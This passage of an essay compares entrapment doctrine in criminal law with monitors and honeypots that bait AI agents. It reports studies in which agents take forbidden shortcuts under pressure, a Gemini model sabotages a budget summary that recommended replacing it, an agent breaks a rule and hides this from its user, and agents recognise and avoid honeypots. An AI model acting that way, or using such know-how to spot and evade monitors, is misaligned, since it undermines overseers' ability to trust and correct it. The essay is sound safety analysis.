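The officer who called Ahmad used the name from the tip, which Ahmad did not deny, and asked whether Ahmad could help out. The officer asked for drugs only after Ahmad asked what the caller needed. In the call to Williams, the other defendant, the officer confirmed the name and immediately asked for a quantity of cocaine.

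All nine judges agreed that the police had not entrapped Ahmad. The five in the majority reasoned that his reply supported the tip before the officer made the offer. The same five held that the police had entrapped Williams, because a bare tip from an unverified source isn't enough for reasonable suspicion, and confirming a first name did not make the tip's claim about drugs more reliable. Police can't use a target's answer to an offer to justify making it. The majority also said that an officer's words in such a call become an offer when the target could commit the offence just by answering "yes".

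The other four would have upheld both convictions, because in each case the police had a factual basis for a genuine inquiry into a single phone number. They thought the difference between the calls was trivial, and that an informed member of the public would be bewildered to see one prosecution succeed and the other fail. Their view is reasonable for these two men, who both seemed to know what the caller wanted. The majority's rule makes more sense for other people police might call, because if an unverified tip were enough, anyone could expose a stranger to a police test by reporting a phone number.

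#### How precise an online space must be

Police can reach thousands of people through a website, whereas a phone number normally leads to one. The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Ramelson* (2022) concerned Project Raphael, an operation near Toronto in which police targeted men who tried to buy sex from minors. Police placed ads in the escort section of Backpage, a classified advertising site. The ads hinted at extreme youth but gave an age of 18, the lowest the site allowed. After a man agreed by text message to pay for sex, the undercover officer claimed to be under 18. Police arrested 104 men who still came to a hotel room during 20 days of operation.

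Mr Ramelson argued that the police had tested the users of an entire website. The trial judge eventually agreed, because most activity even in the escort section did not involve minors. The Supreme Court defined the space much more narrowly, as the type of ad in the York Region escort section that emphasised extreme youth. The police had good evidence that buyers were using such ads to find minors. In one two-week investigation, the police had found nine minors advertised there.

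The Court treated this as a space even though the police wrote the ads to which the men replied, and those ads could not have been the source of the suspicion. It reasoned that police had copied a type of ad that already appeared there every day, and that users had to find the ad, open it and text the number before they reached an officer. An online space can therefore consist of a kind of content and a way of using it, and how the police act there may matter as much as where they act.

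There is no fixed limit on size. The police inquiry must be no broader than the evidence allows, and an entire website will rarely qualify, though crime could be so common on a dark-web market that suspicion covers all of it. The judges in *Ahmad* listed several considerations for deciding this:

- how serious the crime is
- how many people and lawful activities the operation affects, and at what time of day
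- whether police chose the place through profiling or reliance on people's vulnerabilities
- how much privacy people expect there
- how important the place is for free expression
- whether police could use less intrusive methods

These are guides, and judges do not need all of them to support the same conclusion. In *Ramelson*, the court gave heavy weight to the seriousness of the offence and the lack of good alternatives. Police had already tried approaching the minors, who were often afraid or unwilling to cooperate.

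Police may offer an opportunity to commit a different offence from the one they suspect, as long as the two are rationally connected and the new one is not disproportionate. The police suspected that buyers were seeking people under 18, but by 2017 the officers were claiming to be 14, which exposed the men to more serious charges. The Court accepted this because the offences covered similar conduct and their minimum sentences differed by only six months.

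Police may not induce an offence even within a properly defined space. AHBL's *The Supreme Court of Canada’s “Project Raphael” Tetralogy* explains that they may not exploit a particular vulnerability such as a mental disability or an addiction. Jaffer, another man arrested in Project Raphael, argued that the courts should take his undiagnosed Asperger's syndrome into account, but his argument failed on the facts.

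The Supreme Court of Canada acknowledged that Project Raphael had probably affected many people who would not have offended on their own, but held that the police had not entrapped Mr Ramelson. Under Canadian law, then, an operation can cause an offence without entrapping the offender, as long as the police had good grounds for being there and only offered an opportunity to offend.

### Incitement under the European Convention

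The European Court of Human Rights approaches entrapment through the right to a fair trial. In Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal (1998), two plain-clothes officers asked a small-time drug user to find them heroin, and the search led them to Teixeira de Castro. He had no criminal record, the police had no prior reason to suspect him, and he had to get the heroin from someone else. The Court held that the officers had incited the offence rather than investigating in an "essentially passive" manner, and that using their evidence made the trial unfair from the outset.

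Taken literally, the Strasbourg court's requirement that undercover police remain "essentially passive" would rule out even asking a dealer for drugs. Schmitt-Leonardy writes in *Entrapment & Evidence* that police legitimately need undercover agents for some investigations but can't always keep them passive. The House of Lords did not think the requirement conflicted with English law, and later cases suggest that the Strasbourg court itself does not apply it literally.

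Ramanauskas v. Lithuania (2008) clarified the European Court of Human Rights' standard for incitement. Ramanauskas, a prosecutor, accepted a bribe after repeated offers from a man who turned out to be an anti-corruption officer. Lithuania argued that the officer had at first acted privately. The Court still held the state responsible, particularly because the authorities had later authorised the operation and used its results. It defined incitement as influence, exerted to obtain evidence and prosecute, that leads someone to commit an offence they would not otherwise have committed. If a defendant's claim of incitement is not wholly improbable, the prosecution must disprove it.

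In Bannikova v. Russia (2010), the Court set out how it examines such claims. It first considers whether the police joined criminal activity already under way or started it. Signs of incitement include renewing an offer after a refusal, offering more than the usual price, and appealing to compassion by mentioning withdrawal symptoms. If the record doesn't settle the matter, the Court examines whether the defendant had a fair chance to contest the operation before the national courts. Bannikova lost because recorded phone calls showed she had been arranging to sell cannabis before the undercover purchase.

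The European Court of Human Rights' *Akbay and Others v. Germany* (2020) extended this protection to some people whom the police never approached. A police informer had offered Namik Akbay a supposedly safe route for smuggling drugs through a German port, and others joined the plan. According to the Court's summary of the complaint, *Akbay v. Germany* (2017), a Berlin court had found that the state unlawfully incited Akbay but had only reduced his sentence. The Court ruled that the reduction was not enough, following *Furcht v. Germany* (2014), which held that a lighter sentence can't make up for using evidence obtained by incitement.

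The Court also found a violation in the case of a second man, whom the police had incited only indirectly. For indirect incitement, it considers whether the police could foresee that their target would recruit others, whether police conduct also determined what the recruit did, and whether the national courts treated the recruit as an accomplice. A third man's claim failed because the police had not determined his conduct. The test for indirect incitement comes closer than the others to the spillover that investigators see in networks, where a monitor can change the behaviour of agents it never contacts. But the recruit has to show a link between the police and the recruit's own part in the offence, and a rise in the group's average would not be enough.

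### Judging the person or the operation

The table sets out what each court asks and who bears the risk if the evidence is unclear.

| Test | What the court asks | Who must prove it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal entrapment defence | Was the defendant ready before the government's first contact? | The prosecution, beyond reasonable doubt, once there is evidence of inducement | Acquittal |
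| US objective test (Model Penal Code) | Did the methods risk drawing in people who were not ready? | The defendant | Acquittal |
| US due process | Was the government's conduct outrageous? | The defendant | Dismissal of the charges |
| England | Did the police do more than offer an unexceptional opportunity, so that a trial would bring justice into disrepute? | The defendant | Stay |
| Canada | Did the police make an offer without proper grounds, or induce the offence? | The defendant, on the balance of probabilities | Stay |
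| European Court of Human Rights | Did the police incite an offence that would not otherwise have happened, and could the defendant contest this? | The prosecution, unless the claim is wholly improbable | Exclusion of the evidence, or an equivalent remedy |

The best reason for judging the person is that the same offer can affect people differently. Suppose an officer offers to buy heroin from two people, one who sells it every week and one who never has, and both agree. The officer has created a new offender only in the second case. If a court frees the regular dealer because the officer was too pushy, it frees him because of pressure that probably made no difference to what he did.

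A defendant's readiness to commit the offence is hard to establish directly, so a court usually has to infer it from past convictions, things the defendant said to the undercover agent, or a quick acceptance of the agent's offer. As Frankfurter warned in *Sherman*, a defendant who claims entrapment risks having the jury hold an old record against them. The test also gives police the most freedom with people who have a record, including those who are trying to stop, such as Sherman, who was in treatment when the informer found him.

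Judging the operation avoids much of this. A judge can examine what the officers knew and did, and officers can learn the limits before they start. This approach also protects people who never appear in court. Most of the men who answered the ads in Project Raphael apparently broke off contact as soon as they learned the supposed age. A test of predisposition does not protect them, because nobody prosecuted them, but a rule about where police may make offers limits how many such people are tested.

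Under the objective test, the verdict can have little to do with whether the operation caused the offence. Williams went free because the officer asked too soon, though he might well have sold cocaine to the next caller. The convictions in Project Raphael stood because the operation was narrow enough, even though some of the men might never have sought out a minor. Judges can also disagree under this test about what counts as decent police conduct, as Rehnquist worried in Russell.

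Predisposition matters more when a court is deciding whether to punish someone, because it concerns what that person would have done without the operation. Police conduct is a more useful test for deciding which operations to allow, since nobody knows in advance who will turn out to be ready to commit the offence. A court that considers only one of these can reach a bad result even if it gets the facts right. English judges have the advantage of being able to weigh both, though this makes the outcome harder to predict.

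Better records would help courts apply any of these tests. If police counted how many people received an offer, how many refused and how many accepted only after a second request, a court could at least see whether the offer was drawing in people who had shown no earlier interest. Police kept no such count in Project Raphael. The Supreme Court of Canada recognised that this could be unfair to defendants, who have to prove entrapment without the data, and advised police to consider recording such data in a way that limits the intrusion on privacy.

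## Testing whether a monitor entrapped an AI agent

A monitor can plant bait, an opportunity for misconduct, to see which AI agents take it. Security engineers call this a honeypot. An agent that takes the bait cannot plead entrapment, because it is not a defendant in court, and its operator can shut it down for any reason or none. So it is fair to ask why it matters whether the monitor caused the misconduct.

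### What remains of the doctrine

The main reason to test for entrapment is that whoever decides whether to retrain, restrict or shut down an agent needs to know what it would do with no monitor around. If the monitor's offer caused the misconduct, the report is weak evidence of how the agent would behave without that offer.

A monitor that baits agents on a live network, rather than in a sealed test, could also cause real harm. An agent that takes the bait might attack a real system or post a technique that other agents copy, as agents did in Vaid's experiments after a single planted cheat.

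Operators have an interest too, because people may blame them for what their agents did. *Honeypots for AI Agents*, a blog post by a network security engineer, recommends planting fake passwords and keys where a misbehaving agent would look. Such traps traditionally raise few false alarms, since nobody has a legitimate use for a fake. But the post also describes agents that would touch one for quite different reasons. An agent with too many permissions may read the fake along with everything else in a folder. Another may be following instructions that an outsider hid in a web page, and a third may run on software that someone has tampered with. The alert looks the same in each case, and it never shows that the operator wanted the agent to steal anything.

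Bait can also make AI systems trust their overseers less. Some researchers hope to bargain honestly with AI systems, for instance by offering a misaligned model something it values if it reveals the signals it uses to collude. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* notes that this works best if the AI has some basic trust that the developer is not staging an elaborate lie, because otherwise the developer might have to offer an unreasonable amount. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* suggests that companies adopt an honesty policy early, so that later models can find a long public discussion of it. A long public record of fake offers would work against this.

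### Inducement and predisposition as probabilities

An investigator who can run an agent many times can define inducement and predisposition as probabilities and estimate them. For one agent and one kind of misconduct, let

- *p*₀ be the probability of misconduct if the monitor makes no offer
- *p*₁ be the probability when the agent meets an ordinary opportunity, with no pressure to take it
- *p*₂ be the probability when the monitor makes its offer.

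Predisposition is *p*₁, averaged over the opportunities the agent meets in normal work. Inducement is *p*₂ − *p*₀, the whole rise the offer causes. If the agent would otherwise have had no opportunity, *p*₀ is zero and all of the misconduct is induced. The English test of an unexceptional opportunity would roughly allow a rise up to *p*₁ but not the rest, *p*₂ − *p*₁.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured something close to that last difference. The researchers gave ten models seven realistic computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall, and the shortcut was to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. When the rules forbade the shortcut but the approved procedure worked, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210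 runs (1.9%). When the researchers blocked the approved procedure, agents took it in 37 of 210 (17.6%).

Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference, but vague rules added 4.8 percentage points. In runs where the rules allowed the shortcut, agents used it 7.6 points less often if it didn't help with the task. The agents seem to have responded much more to the shortcut's usefulness than to urgent language. A monitor could therefore induce a lot of misconduct without urging it, for example by withholding data that a teammate needs while mentioning a stolen password that would give access to it.

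In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) applied pressure more directly to an earlier generation of models. In 979 simulated scenarios, an agent could finish its task with a safe tool or a forbidden one. The researchers then sent the agent up to twelve increasingly intense messages, for example about deadlines or the threat of being replaced.

| Model | Misconduct without pressure | Misconduct by full pressure | Share due to pressure |
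|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 95% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 23% |

o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash look about equally safe without pressure, but under pressure Gemini looks about as bad as Qwen, though most of Qwen's misconduct needed no pressure. The last column can mislead on its own, because o3 has a high share of induced misconduct but is still by far the safest of the three.

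The rates without pressure are an imperfect measure of predisposition, because the safe tool always returned an error, even before the first message. Part of the rise may also come from repetition, since the agent had up to 12 turns before any pressure and up to 156 by the end. An agent with an independent 5% chance of giving in to each request would have a 46% chance of giving in to at least one of twelve (1 − 0.95¹²), even if later requests were no more persuasive than the first. Repeated requests therefore increase the inducement, and a monitor's report should include how many it made.

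The bait's name also matters. OpenAI's o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 15.8% of scenarios when its name sounded harmful and 59.3% when it sounded harmless, even though the instructions warned about the consequences in both cases. Bait with a harmless-sounding name will catch agents that would have refused it under a name that made the harm clear.

Other researchers separate the two quantities in similar ways. *SchemeArena* (2026) distinguishes the conditions under which agents scheme voluntarily from their ability to scheme with guidance. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) uses a statistical model to estimate how far incitement shifts an AI model's tendencies in either direction.

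### Why bait that catches more agents can prove less

A monitor on a live network usually sees only that an agent took the bait. This is weaker evidence that the agent was predisposed to misbehave if many other agents would have taken it too.

Suppose that 5% of the agents in a network are predisposed to some kind of misconduct. A strong bait, such as a large reward with no apparent risk, attracts 90% of them and 20% of the rest. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an agent that took it was predisposed is

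(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 0.19

A milder bait attracts 60% of the predisposed agents and 1% of the rest, which gives

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.76

The reason is easier to see in a network of 10,000 agents.

| | Strong bait | Milder bait |
|---|---|---|
| Predisposed agents that take it | 450 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Other agents that take it | 1,900 of 9,500 | 95 of 9,500 |
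| All takers | 2,350 | 395 |
| Predisposed share of takers | 19% | 76% |
| Predisposed share of refusers | 0.7% | 2.1% |

The strong bait catches 150 more predisposed agents than the milder one, but also 1,805 more of the others. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the predisposed agents' take rate to the other agents' take rate, which is 4.5 for the strong bait and 60 for the milder one. Making the milder bait more attractive can raise the predisposed agents' rate from 60% to at most 100%, but it can raise the other agents' rate a hundredfold. An operator that judged its monitor by the number of catches would therefore choose the strong bait, despite its weaker evidence, and might report 2,350 dangerous agents where there are 500.

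Strong bait is better for clearing agents, because an agent that refuses it is very unlikely to be predisposed to misbehave. An investigator who wants to know which agents to trust might reasonably use it, as long as nobody treats the agents that take it as guilty.

Some security tools adapt the bait to the target. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes a system called AgentSnare that adds fake files and services during an attack, based on what the agent has done so far. This is a sensible way to keep an attacker busy and away from the real systems. But taking such bait is weak evidence of predisposition, for the same reason that replying to a pen pal who mirrored the target's interests was weak evidence in *Jacobson*.

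Google DeepMind researchers describe something closer to the milder kind in *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post about two of their papers. They gave models coding tasks in the company's real research code, without adding any weaknesses to it. In one task, the model reviewed a series of changes that included an upgrade to the software that detects scheming. A misaligned model might look for an excuse to cancel the upgrade, which a model just doing its job would have no reason to do. The researchers consider it strong evidence of misalignment if a model does this unprompted, which in effect assumes that well-behaved models would do it very rarely.

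*AutoHoney* describes a similar method, but the models in its tests had been given artificial goals. Even a goal as arbitrary as promoting mechanical pencils led to substantial scheming. The models also schemed more when threats were more serious and tasks were broader, while urgency had little effect. These results help in designing bait, but they don't show how often a model without an artificial goal would take it.

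The calculation is harder in practice for two reasons. An investigator has to know the take rate among agents that aren't predisposed, which means first trying the bait on agents with a good record in ordinary work. Agents also don't vary independently, since many run on the same few models. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues recorded. If the predisposed 5% of a network are all copies of one model, knowing which model an agent runs on may be more informative than any bait, and catching a second agent that runs on the same model adds less evidence than the formula would give.

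### Honeypots for rogue agents

*We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots*, a forum post Ozyrus wrote when Claude 3.7 was new, proposes bait for agents that have escaped human control and are trying to keep running. The bait would be products or services that such agents badly need but businesses and individuals would find nearly useless. When Ozyrus asked Claude for ideas for a "Cyberpunk story", its suggestions included cloud servers that require almost no proof of identity, server farms that look abandoned, and cryptocurrency mining pools without identity checks.

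The definition is good by the Bayesian measure because it requires that rogue agents take the bait often and everyone else rarely does. Most of the examples don't meet it, because other people want the same things. Criminals and some people who just value their privacy also want servers without identity checks, and human hackers routinely look for neglected machines.

In an early honeypot study, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) put deliberately vulnerable servers on ten internet addresses. They hid instructions in the servers' text that simple attack software would ignore but a language model might follow. They also measured response times, because the models in their own tests usually replied within 1.7 seconds and a person needs longer. In about three months they recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and found eight possible AI agents. One of the eight often took more than ten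 seconds between commands, so it was probably a person.

About one attempt in a million came from a possible agent. A test that wrongly flagged one attempt in a million would have produced about eight flags even if no agent had visited. Agents are far more common now than in January 2025, which makes each flag more credible. But an agent that breaks into a server is not necessarily rogue, because a person may have sent it.

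The hidden offer to the Tencent Cloud agents was closer to what Ozyrus had in mind, because a person who wanted the map data could open the app. But asking a stranger for map data is not misconduct, so an agent that replied showed what it was working on but revealed little about whether it was inclined to misbehave.

Bait for rogue agents could also induce misconduct in ordinary ones. Free anonymous computing power might tempt an agent that has nearly used up its budget and is only trying to finish its task. A monitor could make the bait milder by charging the normal price and not advertising, so that only an agent that went looking would find it.

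Ozyrus also suggested setting out the bait early, while few rogue agents existed, to get a baseline, and then using the number of takers as a "threat barometer". This seems more promising than judging individual takers. A sharp rise soon after the release of a new model would be informative even if nobody could tell which takers were rogue, as long as neither the bait nor the behaviour of human visitors had changed.

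The barometer would have several layers of traps, from obvious ones to well-hidden ones that only a capable agent would find. Activity at the obvious traps alone would suggest an early stage. But if nothing triggers the hidden traps, either no capable agent exists or capable agents recognise the traps. Ozyrus concedes that a superintelligent system would probably recognise them, but argues that they could still catch weaker agents and make others waste effort on checking. Commenters worried that descriptions of the traps would end up in future models' training data.

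Ozyrus's plan was to disconnect an agent from the real world after catching it once, move it into a simulation, and eliminate it only if it did something harmful there. Seeing an agent take bait once can't replace the many observations a simulation would provide, preferably of how the agent behaves when it has ordinary opportunities to do harm.

### The same agent, with and without the offer

Unlike a court, an investigator with access to a model can run it hundreds of times with and without the offer, and can change one feature of the offer at a time.

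Google DeepMind researchers used an AI investigator for this kind of test. In one scenario, a Gemini model had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it. The model sabotaged the work in 6.2% of runs, but in only 0.2% after the investigator removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model).

Such comparisons hold only for the context tested. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, asked seven models to choose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. A sentence about being under pressure raised the models' discount rate for later rewards 2.8-fold in a new conversation, but 12.6-fold after a calm set of answers to the same questions. So if a monitor has talked to an agent for weeks before making an offer, testing the offer on a fresh copy could give a badly wrong estimate of how strong an inducement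 it was. The test copy needs the whole conversation, and the comparison copy needs an equally long one without the monitor's influence.

The operator may also have updated the agent between the misconduct and the test, and an outsider often can't get the old version. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) points out that repeated sampling makes it easy to check whether a model's answers are consistent, but that results also have to be stable from one version to the next.

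Predisposition is usually harder to measure than inducement because ordinary misconduct is rare. If an agent behaves well in 300 ordinary runs, its rate of misconduct could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For an agent that handles a million tasks a day, that could mean up to 10,000 violations daily. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes testing whether models will misbehave when they can as a significantly harder scientific problem than testing what they can do.

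Agents that recognise bait distort the results. Some attack agents already skip machines that they suspect of being honeypots, according to *Say Shibboleth*. Suppose that 90% of the predisposed agents in the earlier example recognise the milder bait and leave it alone, while the others behave as before. The take rate among predisposed agents falls from 60% to 6%, and the probability that a taker was predisposed falls from 76% to 24%. Most of the agents that took the bait would then not have been predisposed, and the predisposed agents that recognised it would appear safe. Recognising a test can also lead an agent to misbehave. The Google DeepMind researchers saw Gemini do this after it concluded that a scenario was a test of deception that it ought to pass.

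### Whether inducement matters if the agent is unsafe anyway

A simpler view is that an agent is unsafe if anyone can induce it to misbehave, so it doesn't matter who did. A reply in the discussion of *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies* comes close to this, treating oversensitivity to trigger phrases as effectively a form of misalignment on the grounds that people will never keep all such phrases away from models.

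There are good reasons for this view. Scammers and hostile agents won't limit themselves to ordinary opportunities, and agents recruited one another on the board behind the Hugging Face attack. The law tolerates people who might give in to a large enough bribe because it can't lock them all up, but an operator can reject a model just because it might give in.

The danger still depends on how often an agent meets such conditions. If *w* is the share of its tasks that involve strong pressure, its overall rate of misconduct is

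(1 − *w*) × *p*(no pressure) + *w* × *p*(pressure)

Using the rates from Sehwag and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash would misbehave in about 4% of tasks and Qwen 3 8B in 58% if 1% of tasks involved pressure. If half of them did, the figures would be 41% and 67%. A monitor's bait can help estimate *p*(pressure), the rate of misbehavior under pressure, but not *w*, the share of tasks that involve pressure, because the monitor chose when to apply it.

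Vulnerability and spontaneous misconduct need different remedies. If misconduct depends on an outside offer or a badly designed situation, the operator can often change the situation. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues retested two Gemini models with the approved procedure blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, and so did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. These numbers are small, but Ozer and Nti found something similar in a larger test. Five of their seven models had often cheated, without anyone tempting them, on coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions. After the researchers added a sentence saying that the instructions took priority, none of the seven cheated in 280 attempts.

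Those fixes are less likely to help when an agent breaks a clear rule that it could easily have followed. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from an official tutorial, that received an unexpected reply from a tool. In its reasoning, the agent identified the rule and a safe way to refuse, but it broke the rule and hid this from the user. There was no hostile message to filter out and no ambiguity to clear up. The developer would probably have to change how it trains the model, and until then the operator would have to limit what the agent can reach or check its work. An operator that mistook this for vulnerability might install a message filter and leave the problem in place, while one that made the opposite mistake might withdraw a useful model that needed only a clearer instruction.

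*model ethology for understanding average case alignment* suggests an order of work that avoids some of this confusion. Researchers would first collect misbehaviour from real or realistic use, then hold the model fixed and vary the conditions to see which ones trigger it. An investigator would then use bait to explain misconduct that had already happened without it, and could test copies of the agent in a laboratory instead of on a live network.

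## Escalation: how an undercover participant can drive a group further

A monitor can use bait to test whether a single agent will misbehave. A monitor that takes part for longer can also change what a whole group is willing and able to do, even if it never offers bait. Police informants have changed political groups in this way many times, sometimes on purpose and sometimes because they had to fit in.

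In 1974 the sociologist Gary T. Marx published an article on informants and provocateurs that, according to Inside Higher Ed, analysed dozens of infiltrated groups. An informant only has to report, while a provocateur urges or enables the group to go further than it otherwise would, but the same person often does both. Marx's later paper *Ironies of Social Control* distinguishes escalation, where authorities unintentionally encourage rule-breaking, from covert facilitation, where they do it deliberately. An operator who only wants information has more reason to worry about escalation, because nobody planned it and nobody may be looking for it.

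### How infiltrators push groups further

An infiltrator may have to break the law to prove loyalty. *External Efforts to Damage or Facilitate Social Movements* (Marx, 1979) describes an FBI informant in the Ku Klux Klan who had beaten people severely and attacked black customers in restaurants. The FBI formally barred informants from violence, but the informant understood that he "couldn't be an angel and be a good informant". An operator could control an AI monitor more tightly by blocking the tools it would need for an attack, but the monitor would then fail any loyalty test that required an attack.

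Other groups are willing to break the law but don't know how. Robert Hardy, an FBI informant, joined activists who planned to raid a draft board office in Camden, New Jersey. He taught them to cut glass quietly, open locked file cabinets and walk along the edge of a roof. "I taught them everything they knew," he said later. A jury acquitted the raiders in 1973.

The most serious risk with AI monitors may be that they supply skill the group lacks. An operator would probably choose a capable model, which could remove the group's main obstacle just by fixing a teammate's code. If the agents want to break into a system but keep failing, one correct answer from the monitor could do more to help them succeed than encouragement would.

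Rewards can also push an infiltrator towards more serious findings. Marx describes American police forces that let arrested people work off their charges by helping to catch others. Under one scheme, an informant earned one point for each marijuana purchase and two for harder drugs, and police dropped the charges once the informant reached a fixed total, such as ten. In a 1973 case, the Drug Enforcement Administration told two informants to arrange a heroin shipment. The informants recruited a buyer in the United States and a seller in Asia, but the agency planned to prosecute only the courier.

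Infiltrators who need results sometimes invent them. Inside Higher Ed reports that the police file on Martin Glaberman, a Detroit writer, recorded paramilitary training in his basement in the late 1960s, although his house had no basement. Developers could create a similar bias in an AI monitor by training it to produce more reports, or more alarming ones, even though it doesn't need money or leniency.

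Finally, a group may harden because its members fear infiltration. Marx argues that police attention can convince activists that they are a genuine threat, bring them closer together and weaken their belief in peaceful reform. But the same fear can ruin a group. The FBI forged documents to make William Albertson, a Communist Party leader, look like an informer. The party expelled him after almost thirty years, and the FBI boasted in a memo that the turmoil had crippled the party's New York branch. In *What if she's from the FBI?* (2008), Cunningham and Noakes examine how such tactics harm individual activists as well as their groups. AI agents can react defensively too, like the one that made a backup page on the German wiki.

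It is hard to say how often infiltration makes a group more dangerous. Many of Marx's cases became public because activists stole FBI files or former agents talked, so dramatic cases are probably overrepresented. He also found that the Klan, the Communist Party and the Black Panthers weakened under government pressure while the antiwar movement kept growing, and he was cautious about attributing either result to the government.

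In a rare count, The Nation's *The Wonderful American World of Informers and Agents Provocateurs* reports that 49 of the 158 people prosecuted after FBI terrorism stings up to 2011 (31%) had joined plots that an FBI operative led. The figure doesn't show what those 49 would have done if no operative had been involved, and it leaves out groups that the FBI infiltrated without prosecuting anyone.

Provocation can also end a series of crimes. After bombings of churches and synagogues around Meridian, Mississippi, the FBI and local police helped pay two Klansmen $36,500 to arrange for two suspected bombers to attack a Jewish businessman's home. Police were waiting there. One suspect died, the other was arrested, and the bombings stopped. The payment brought about one attempted bombing but may have prevented several more, so counting only that night's crime would misstate the operation's overall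 effect.

### Azef and the Combat Organization

Yevno Azef was a paid informer for the Okhrana, the secret police of the Russian Empire. From 1904 to 1908 he also led the Combat Organization, the terrorist wing of the Socialist Revolutionary Party. In those years its members killed the interior minister, Vyacheslav von Plehve, and the tsar's uncle, Grand Duke Sergei. Meanwhile, Azef betrayed other plots and comrades to the police. He fled to Germany after the revolutionary Vladimir Burtsev unmasked him.

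Azef fits two of Marx's mechanisms well. He gave the group experienced leadership, and its successes protected him. Party leaders found it hard to believe that the man behind Plehve's death worked for Plehve's own police, and they dismissed several warnings about him.

It is less clear how much of the violence Azef caused. The Combat Organization had already killed an interior minister, Dmitry Sipyagin, in 1902 under an earlier leader, so Azef did not turn a peaceful group violent. Prime Minister Pyotr Stolypin told the Russian parliament in 1909 that there was no proof that Azef had been anything more than an informer. The historian Anna Geifman has argued that he was neither a true double agent nor a provocateur. The group's collapse after his exposure doesn't settle the question, because it may have been unable to operate without him, or its members may no longer have trusted one another.

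The police could not settle it either, because they depended heavily on what Azef chose to tell them.

### *R v Nuttall*

John Nuttall and Amanda Korody, a couple in British Columbia with a history of drug addiction, planted what they thought were pressure-cooker bombs outside the provincial legislature on 1 July 2013. They had spent months with undercover officers of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), who had made sure the explosives could not go off.

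A jury found them guilty of terrorism offences in June 2015. They immediately applied for a stay on the ground of entrapment (Holzman, 2016), and the judge granted it in July 2016. The province's Court of Appeal dismissed the prosecution's appeal on 19 December 2018 (Public Prosecution Service of Canada, *Judicial Stay in Terrorism Case Upheld by Court of Appeal*, 2018).

The appeal judges disagreed with part of the first ruling. They thought the police had reasonable suspicion of criminal activity, so the investigation itself was legitimate, but they objected to what the officers did next. Pender Litigation's *Undercover Operation Was “A Travesty of Justice”* quotes Justice Elizabeth Bennett's finding that the officers "pushed and pushed and pushed" the couple to come up with a workable plan. CTV News' *Appeal in terror case dismissed by B.C.'s top court* (2018) reports that she also found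 the RCMP had known early on that the two could not carry out an attack by themselves.

Prosecutors argued on appeal that the judge had no basis for concluding that the police had manipulated the couple, Smart reports. After the 2016 ruling, the prosecutor Peter Eccles said that Nuttall and Korody had planted the devices and that "they meant it", according to Blue Line's *Charges stayed for entrapment*. Nuttall's lawyer, Marilyn Sandford, told Global News that it was a "police-manufactured crime".

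Both lawyers could be right, since the couple may have wanted to kill people but been incapable of it until the officers helped. Of the three cases, this one most clearly shows an undercover operation supplying what a group lacked, because the courts made findings about ability as well as intent. A monitor that works with weak agents could have the same effect. An agent that talks about sabotage but can't plan it is much more dangerous when a competent monitor keeps helping it.

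### The plot to kidnap Governor Whitmer

In October 2020 American authorities announced that they had stopped a plot to kidnap Gretchen Whitmer, the governor of Michigan, over her pandemic restrictions. An FBI informant with army experience had joined a militia group and helped train its members. An undercover agent had posed as someone who could supply explosives.

Authorities charged fourteen men. Courthouse News' *Sixth Circuit upholds convictions of men charged in plot* (2025) counts five convictions but leaves out four men who pleaded guilty. Juries acquitted the other five. In April 2022, the first federal jury acquitted Daniel Harris and Brandon Caserta but could not agree on Adam Fox and Barry Croft, whom a second jury convicted that August. A state jury acquitted the remaining three men in 2023.

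The defence argued that Fox and Croft were "big talkers" whom undercover agents had goaded into action. Prosecutors answered this more directly at the second trial. According to the legal commentary in Michigan Public's *Strategy shift led to convictions in Whitmer kidnapping plot* (2022), they focused on what the two men had done before they met anyone from the FBI. Prosecutors said the men already had Whitmer and violence in mind by then.

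Fox received sixteen years in prison and Croft nearly twenty. They argued on appeal that the trial judge's rulings had weakened their entrapment defence. The Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions in April 2025 in *United States of America v. Adam Dean Fox* (2025). CBS News' *Court affirms convictions of 2 key people in plot* reports that the judges thought any errors were harmless because the jury had heard recordings of the men plotting "without reluctance". According to ArcaMax, the judges also noted that Fox had proposed the kidnapping and taken part in both reconnaissance trips to Whitmer's home. Croft (2025) petitioned the US Supreme Court that July, arguing that the appeals court should have used a stricter test for harmless error.

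Neither the acquittals nor the convictions show how much the FBI contributed to the plot. The jurors who acquitted Harris and Caserta gave no reasons, and they may have doubted that the two men ever joined it. Evidence from before the first contact counts strongly against entrapment, but judging escalation also requires knowing how far the group would have got without the training, the organisation and the promise of explosives. No jury had to decide that, and the recordings can't show it because informants were present when the plans took shape.

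### Threshold cascades

Marx's examples mostly concern people whom an infiltrator dealt with directly. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter developed a model that shows how a small influence can spread far beyond those people. In the model, each member of a group has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that member does.

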